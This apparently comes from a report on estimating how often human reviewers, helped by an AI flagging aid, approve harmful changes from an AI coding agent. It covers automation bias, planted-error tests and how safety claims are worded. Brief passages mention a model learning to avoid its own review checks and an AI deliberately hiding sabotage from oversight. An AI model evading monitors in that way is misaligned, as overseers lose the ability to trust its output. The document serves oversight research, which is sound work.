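Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a change of this kind in real code review. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the rate at which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same repositories.

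The odds of approval rose by a factor of 1.9, close to the ratio of 1.7 between the multipliers of 22 and 13. This only loosely supports the multipliers, because most of the approved changes may have been sound. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have been right to approve more.

### What experiments on code review suggest

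The assumed 10% is much lower than the miss rates in experiments on security review. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, mostly experienced developers, to review a 160-line change containing two vulnerabilities. The code wrote passwords to an error log and used an outdated method to protect them. Reviewers with no special instructions missed the first vulnerability 97% of the time and the second 79%. Asking reviewers to look for security problems reduced these rates to 54% and 39%, and adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement.

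The rate also depends on how familiar the flaw is. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 28 of 80 reviewers (35%) missed an SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and 52 of 66 (79%) missed a less familiar flaw with the same underlying cause. After being warned that the code contained a vulnerability, 13 of the 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 found the other flaw.

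The assumed 5% for the aid is also optimistic. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 known bugs from open-source projects. People had caught half of these bugs during review and found the rest only after the code had been accepted. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, left 28.1% of the bugs out of its five most important comments. AI reviewers did considerably worse on two large company repositories, where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

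At an unaided miss probability of 0.10 and an odds ratio of 22, the limit is 12%, and an aid that missed 28% would be well above it. But if reviewers alone would miss 46%, the average for instructed reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, the limit rises to 47%. A fairly unreliable aid can therefore still help reviewers who would otherwise miss a lot.

The benchmark also shows that some bugs are hard for both people and the AI. The AI missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 35.8% of those that people had missed, an odds ratio of 2.2. Reliance did not cause this, because those people had not seen the AI's comments. In the worked example, an odds ratio of 2.2 means that the reviewer would miss about 19% of the changes that the aid misses, even if she ignored the aid. Replacing the 0.10 in the second term with 0.19 raises the total from 0.024 to 0.028 with no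 automation bias, and from 0.054 to 0.061 with the odds ratio of 22 for automation bias.

Flaws in AI-written code may be harder still for an AI to detect. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI built from the same underlying model as its coding agent. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of known issues in human-written code than in the agent's code. OpenAI also let it miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a noisy tool. A company that adopts such an aid accepts a higher q to keep h1 low.

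An experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, allows rough estimates of the other two inputs. Twenty-nine developers each reviewed up to three programs with planted issues, under different conditions. GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average. When developers started from one of these reviews, they found a median of 50% of the issues, the same as when they worked alone.

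If the developers kept every correct entry in GPT-4's review, they found only 8 of the 58 percentage points that GPT-4 had missed, which means they missed 86% of them. Compared with an unaided miss rate of 50%, this gives an odds ratio of about 6. If they kept only 89% of the correct entries, the average share they kept of everything GPT-4 listed, the odds ratio is about 4. These figures mix medians with averages and may partly reflect problems that are hard for both GPT-4 and people.

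Tufano and colleagues also found that developers concentrated on the lines that the AI had commented on. The best AI reviewer in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues made about six comments per review, so a human reviewer could be busy with those while a serious bug went unmentioned.

In a third condition, the researchers gave the developers a list of all the planted issues and told them an AI had written it. The developers nearly always kept the whole list. The published statistical model implies that they dropped about 1% of correct entries, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 4%, so the assumed 2% for h1 is plausible. But the list contained no false alarms that might have made them distrust it.

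Records from ordinary work are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, but a developer can ignore a finding without marking it. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 45% of developers reported frequently seeing AI comments that the code's author had not interacted with. Neither figure measures how often people dismiss a correct warning about a harmful change.

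Putting these results into the calculation gives a much higher total:

| | Assumed inputs | Inputs from code review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaided miss probability | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Aid's miss probability | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Correct flags dismissed | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total if mistakes are independent | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| Total with an odds ratio of 4 to 6 | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0.23 to 0.25 |

The aid still halves the number of harmful changes approved, but the total is more than six times as high as with the assumed inputs. The second column isn't a forecast for any real company, since it combines results for different flaws, reviewers and AI systems. Volunteers in an online experiment may also try less hard than people reviewing their own company's code. Even so, anyone who claims an unaided miss rate of 10% needs to provide evidence for it.

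### Replacing single values with distributions

The fixed values don't show how little an analyst may know about each input. For SPAR-H, the NRC outlined a way to represent this uncertainty with a *beta distribution*, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve can be narrow for a well-measured probability and wide for a poorly measured one.

Suppose the company knows each of the three assumed probabilities about as well as it would after a test on 100 cases. The two multipliers need distributions that cannot go below 0 but have no upper limit, so bell curves on the logarithmic scale suit them. The automation-bias multiplier runs from 1.44 to 22, with a middle value of 5.6, which happens to lie within the rough range from code review. The accountability factor runs from 0.25 to 1, the range given earlier for examined justification.

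| Input | Middle or average value | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct flags dismissed, h1 | 0.02 | 0.004 to 0.05 | 60% |
| Automation-bias multiplier | 5.6 | 1.44 to 22 | 17% |
| Aid's miss probability, q | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 10% |
| Accountability factor | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 4% |
| Unaided miss probability, h0 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.15 | 3% |
| Combinations of inputs | | | 6% |

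Analysts usually estimate the uncertainty in a total like this by simulating it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, but this formula is simple enough to work out more directly. If the inputs are independent, the total has an average of 0.032 and a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.06. It has roughly a two in three chance of exceeding 0.024, the figure for independent mistakes.

### Which inputs matter most

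An input's share in the table is the part of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst knew that input exactly. For the three probabilities in the formula, the variance is approximately

(1 − q)²·Var(h1) + q²·Var(h2) + (h2 − h1)²·Var(q)

where q, h1 and h2 stand for their averages. The average of h2 is 0.27 and its standard deviation is 0.17, twelve times the standard deviation of h1. But the formula multiplies h2 by only 0.05 and h1 by 0.95, so uncertainty about h1 contributes more.

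*PSA Integration* reports a different ranking, in which the AI's reliability and the automation bias dominate the uncertainty in a preliminary analysis of AI advisers. Both rankings can be right, because a ranking depends on how uncertain each input is. If the company checked 1,000 correct flags and again found that reviewers dismissed 2% of them, h1's share would fall to 13%. The automation-bias multiplier would then have the largest share, at 38%, followed by the aid's miss probability at 22%. The standard deviation of the total would fall from 0.017 to 0.012.

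The ranking also assumes that each distribution is centred correctly. With every input at its middle or average value, the total is 0.031. Raising the aid's miss probability to the benchmark's 0.28 increases the total to 0.081, and raising the unaided miss probability to 0.46 increases it to 0.054. Both published values lie far outside the ranges in the table. The unaided miss probability accounts for only 3% of the uncertainty, but if the assumed 10% is wrong, it could still be the most serious mistake in the analysis.

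The company should first check whether q and h0 are near their assumed values, and only then try to narrow the estimate of h1. A better estimate of the accountability factor would change little.

### Wording the result for a safety argument

A safety argument needs a sentence that a critic could show to be false. "Human review provides a robust safeguard" doesn't qualify, and "reviewers miss 3% of harmful changes" leaves out everything on which the 3% depends. A better version is:

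> Reviewers using the flagging system approve an estimated 3% of the harmful changes that the coding agent submits (90% interval 1% to 6%). This estimate assumes that the system misses about 5% of the harmful changes, that reviewers working alone would miss about 10% of the changes the system misses, that reviewers dismiss about 2% of the system's correct flags, and that someone regularly questions reviewers about a sample of their decisions.

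The wording "the ones it misses" matters because harmful changes that the aid misses may also be harder for the reviewer to catch. A reviewer who misses 10% of harmful changes in general may miss 19% of those the aid misses, and the company would then need to use the 19% figure.

The sentence should also say "assuming" until the company has measured these rates. The web page *Human Reliability Analysis* similarly describes all current error values for operators who work with language models in nuclear plants as illustrative and unsuitable as validated probabilities in a safety case. The interval of 1% to 6% needs the same caution, because it describes uncertainty within the assumptions and does not contain the 23% to 25% from the code-review experiments.

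If the company cannot defend an automation-bias multiplier, it can make the weaker claim that reviewers approve at most 6.9% of harmful changes, however much they rely on the aid, given the same three assumed probabilities. The company can calculate this limit without evidence from pilots, physicians or students, but the limit still depends on the aid's miss rate and on how often reviewers dismiss correct flags.

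The claim should name the versions of both AI systems and lapse when either changes. Yang and colleagues found that the share of bugs caught by the best Claude model rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so a measured miss rate can soon become outdated. A new version of the coding agent might also produce flaws that the aid is worse at detecting. Trębacz and colleagues monitor whether a model that both writes and reviews code learns to avoid its own checks. If it did, q could rise without any visible change in the reviewers' work.

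The 3% is the share of harmful changes that reviewers would approve, so the number they approve also depends on how many harmful changes the agent submits. If it submits 10,000 changes a year and 2% (200) are harmful, reviewers would approve about 6 of them, with a range of roughly 2 to 12. If only 0.1% are harmful, they would approve about one every three years. Whether either number is acceptable depends on what a harmful change could do before someone noticed it.

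## Testing the estimate with planted errors

A company that took its multipliers from studies of pilots, physicians and students can replace many of them with its own data by planting errors. If the aid doesn't flag those errors, the share that reviewers miss is a direct estimate of h2.

### Reliance drills and blind tests

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations deliberately worsen an AI system's output and see whether users still follow it. Someone can edit the output by hand, or hidden instructions can make a language model give a convincing wrong answer. The procedure has five steps: choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm, and correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning. In the paper's example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft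 in 1,000 contains a small but important medical mistake. Hunter and colleagues compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

They define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. A failed drill does not prove over-reliance, because the user might have made the same mistake without the AI. The trial they suggest for evaluating drills does include an unaided group. At least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback.

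*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) recommends similar blind tests for people who use AI to review safety evidence for nuclear plants. Stein argues that automation bias is a risk factor separate from the AI's accuracy. An accuracy test measures how often the AI is wrong, but not whether reviewers will notice. Vigilance may also decline over months or years, as skills fade and people assume that somebody else has checked, so a test at launch may not predict how well reviewers perform two years later.

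This is a good argument for measuring automation bias separately and repeatedly, but a weaker one for adding a separate multiplier. Existing performance-shaping factors already cover some of the causes, and Stein does not propose a value for the multiplier.

Stein would also track how often reviewers accept or change the AI's output, how thoroughly they verify it and how well they document disagreements. A falling rate of changes is ambiguous on its own, but if reviewers also catch fewer planted errors, growing automation bias is a likely explanation. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that human review is meaningful.

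### False images in airport baggage screening

Many airports already plant fake threats in baggage screening on a large scale. Software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, records whether the security officer reports them and gives immediate feedback. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. The software added them to 2.9% of bags.

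The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers found 79% of the items in 1,184 of these covert tests, a lower rate than for the false images. Officers who did better on the false images also did better in the covert tests, with an odds ratio of about 1.5 per standard deviation. The false images therefore helped distinguish stronger officers from weaker ones but understated how often officers missed real items. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the results measure unaided performance rather than automation bias.

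Some false images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 officers on 600 images from a large European airport. One common fault was that threats aligned poorly with the objects around them. They estimated that removing this fault would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The items in the covert tests may have been harder to detect.

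Comparable data on people who review AI output at work are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most writing on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks.

### A design for code review

The company in the worked example could collect flaws that its coding agent has really produced and its aid has really missed, and put them into otherwise sound changes. Reviewers would see each flaw under one of three conditions:

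| What the reviewer sees | What the miss rate estimates |
|---|---|
| The flawed change, which the aid has not flagged | h2 |
| The same change without any aid | The unaided miss probability for these flaws |
| The same change with a correct flag | h1 |

Each reviewer sees a particular flaw only once. The company randomly assigns the condition under which each reviewer sees it, to spread easy flaws and careful reviewers evenly across conditions. The condition without the aid should ideally use newly hired reviewers, since people accustomed to an aid may do worse without it than people who have never used it. The company should also include correct changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

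The planted flaws need to be varied and about as hard to find as the ones the aid really misses. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that repeating a few types of failure can make participants practised at handling them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions of information. People may also find it hard to notice what is absent, so a code-review test should include flaws such as a missing permission check.

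Planted mistakes may be easier to find than flaws an AI system has deliberately hidden. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a separate experiment for hidden flaws, in which an AI system follows instructions to sabotage research and the organisation measures how much of the sabotage its oversight detects.

Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not where. Files with planted errors must therefore have ordinary-looking author names, timestamps and histories, and colleagues who know about a planted error must not review alongside people who don't.

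The test should count final decisions. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI assessments of teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of planted AI errors and 10% of correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% where it was right. A reviewer who writes a doubtful comment but then approves the change still counts as missing the error for h2.

### How many planted errors to use

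If reviewers' true miss probability were 5%, their chance of catching all of 59 planted errors would be

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A test with 59 planted errors and no misses therefore supports a miss probability below 5% at 95% confidence. With one miss the test needs 93 errors, and with two it needs 124. Supporting a miss probability below 1% takes 299 errors with no misses. The company has to fix the number of planted errors in advance, because adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

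This test is demanding, because even reviewers who miss 2% of errors would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time. Given the error rates in earlier experiments, h2 is likely to be far above 5%, so most companies will need to estimate it rather than show that it is small. If reviewers missed 25 of 59 unflagged errors (42%), the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 55%.

Estimating a multiplier takes more data because the miss rates in both conditions are uncertain. If reviewers missed 42 of 100 errors when the aid did not flag them and 10 of 100 without the aid, the odds ratio would be 6.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 14%, the company would need about 1,000 errors in each condition.

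All these figures assume that results are independent. If misses clustered by reviewer as much as they clustered by crew in Skitka's second flight experiment (a factor of 2.6), the test would need about 150 planted errors instead of 59.

### Updating a borrowed estimate

After a small test, a company can use *Bayesian updating* to combine its borrowed estimate with the new data, weighting each by how much information it contains. In the worked example, h2 had an average of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.17. A beta distribution with these values has the same weight as a test with about 5.8 planted errors, of which reviewers missed 1.6.

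Suppose that the company then plants 40 errors that the aid does not flag, and reviewers miss 18. The updated average is

(1.6 + 18) / (5.8 + 40) ≈ 0.43

The standard deviation falls from 0.17 to 0.07. If the other inputs stay the same, the share of harmful changes that reviewers approve rises from 3.2% to about 4.0%. With an unaided miss probability of 0.10, the new h2 implies an odds multiplier of about 6.7. This multiplier already includes the effect of the reviewers' accountability.

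Clustering reduces the weight of the new data. Dividing both the 18 and the 40 by 2.6 gives an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

### Why reviewers look better under test

The test can change the behaviour it measures. If 2% of changes are harmful and the aid misses 5% of those, about 1 in 1,000 changes a reviewer sees is a harmful one that the aid missed. Planting unflagged errors in another 1% of changes makes such failures 11 times as common, and using the airport's rate of 2.9% makes them 30 times as common. When reviewers learn about these failures, the aid appears less reliable and they check more, so the measured h2 is lower than in ordinary work.

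People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an aid. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that miss rates fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback had the same two effects.

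*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from programming. Thirty-six people used a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code that passed the visible checks. In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%). After seeing the results of that round, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a company that measured only the second round would put the miss rate at 49% instead of 72%.

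Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert only briefly. However, the second group contained just six people, and the paper's totals imply one more fixed defect than the two groups account for. If that fix belongs to the second group, the group's rate doubles to 18%.

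A company can limit the bias by planting errors rarely and withholding feedback until the test ends. It can also report results for each reviewer's first planted error separately, or randomly assign teams to different planting rates. If reviewers miss a larger share of planted errors at the lower rate, that share is probably closer to what they miss in ordinary work. But planting errors rarely makes the test slow. At one planted error per 1,000 changes, ten reviewers who each handle 1,000 changes a month need about six months to review 59 planted errors.

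Real defects can also help check the estimate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies record what kind of human review each AI output received, how much AI helped with the review, and when someone discovered any defect. Keeping these records doesn't change how reliable the aid seems, but they omit defects that nobody has found. If even so they imply a higher miss rate than the planted errors do, the planted errors are probably too easy to catch or too frequent.

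### Risks to customers and reviewers

If a reviewer approves a planted error, it could harm customers, so the company needs a reliable way to intercept it before release. Hunter and colleagues would let staff suspend drills during emergencies, and would run drills only in a training environment for work such as nuclear command and control, where misleading someone is always too dangerous. Reviewing without the aid also removes a protection, so the company should use copies of changes when it tests that condition.

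Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious if they expect someone to trick them at any moment. Some may start to reject correct output, or switch to AI tools that the company does not monitor. Debriefing can help, but reviewers also learn from it that the aid has failed, so it should take place after the measurement is complete.

Planted errors are a poor basis for disciplining individuals. Buser and colleagues found that the airport needed between 93 and 189 false images per officer before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. They recommend at least 80% when the scores have consequences for the officer. A code reviewer who sees one planted error a month would take almost eight years to see 93.

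The test would also take 150 hours of reviewers' time, assuming 100 planted errors in each of the three conditions and half an hour per review. Preparing the errors would take additional time.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can ask the following questions of anyone who claims a multiplier for automation bias. Any one of the answers on the right is enough to reject the number, though not necessarily the review process it describes. Until better data exist, the assessor can use the upper limit from the worked example, which needs no multiplier.

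| Question | Answer that should lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure, and how many chances did reviewers have to fail? | The rate includes sound changes, or measures only how often reviewers agree with the aid. |
| What does the multiplier compare? | It compares wrong output with right output, but the base probability comes from people without an aid. |
| Is it a risk ratio or an odds ratio? | Nobody knows, or the calculation gives a probability above 1. |
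| Why should the result apply to this task? | The only reason is that the source is a published experiment on automation bias. |
| Which working conditions does it already include? | The analysis adjusts again for workload, accountability or dependence that the source data already reflect. |
| How do the test errors compare with those the aid really misses? | The test used only convenient or obvious errors. |
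| How often did reviewers meet planted errors? | Errors were far more common than in ordinary work, and the analyst made no allowance for this. |
| How many errors and reviewers does it rest on? | Reviewers missed none of 20 errors, and the company claims a miss rate below 5%. |
| Which versions of the AI systems did the company test? | One of them has changed since, and nobody has repeated the test. |
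| What test result would show that the number is wrong? | No result would. |
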